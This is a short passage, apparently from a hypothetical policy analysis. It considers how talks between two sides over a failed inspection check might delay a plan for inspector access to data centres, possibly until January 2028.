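Such talks could help the two sides agree on how to discuss a failed check before either retaliated, but talks alone wouldn't give inspectors access to a data centre. If the talks took until January 2028 to produce an agreement, every date in the original plan would be a year later. The analyst would also have to re-estimate the missing research, because another year of published training methods would have reduced it.
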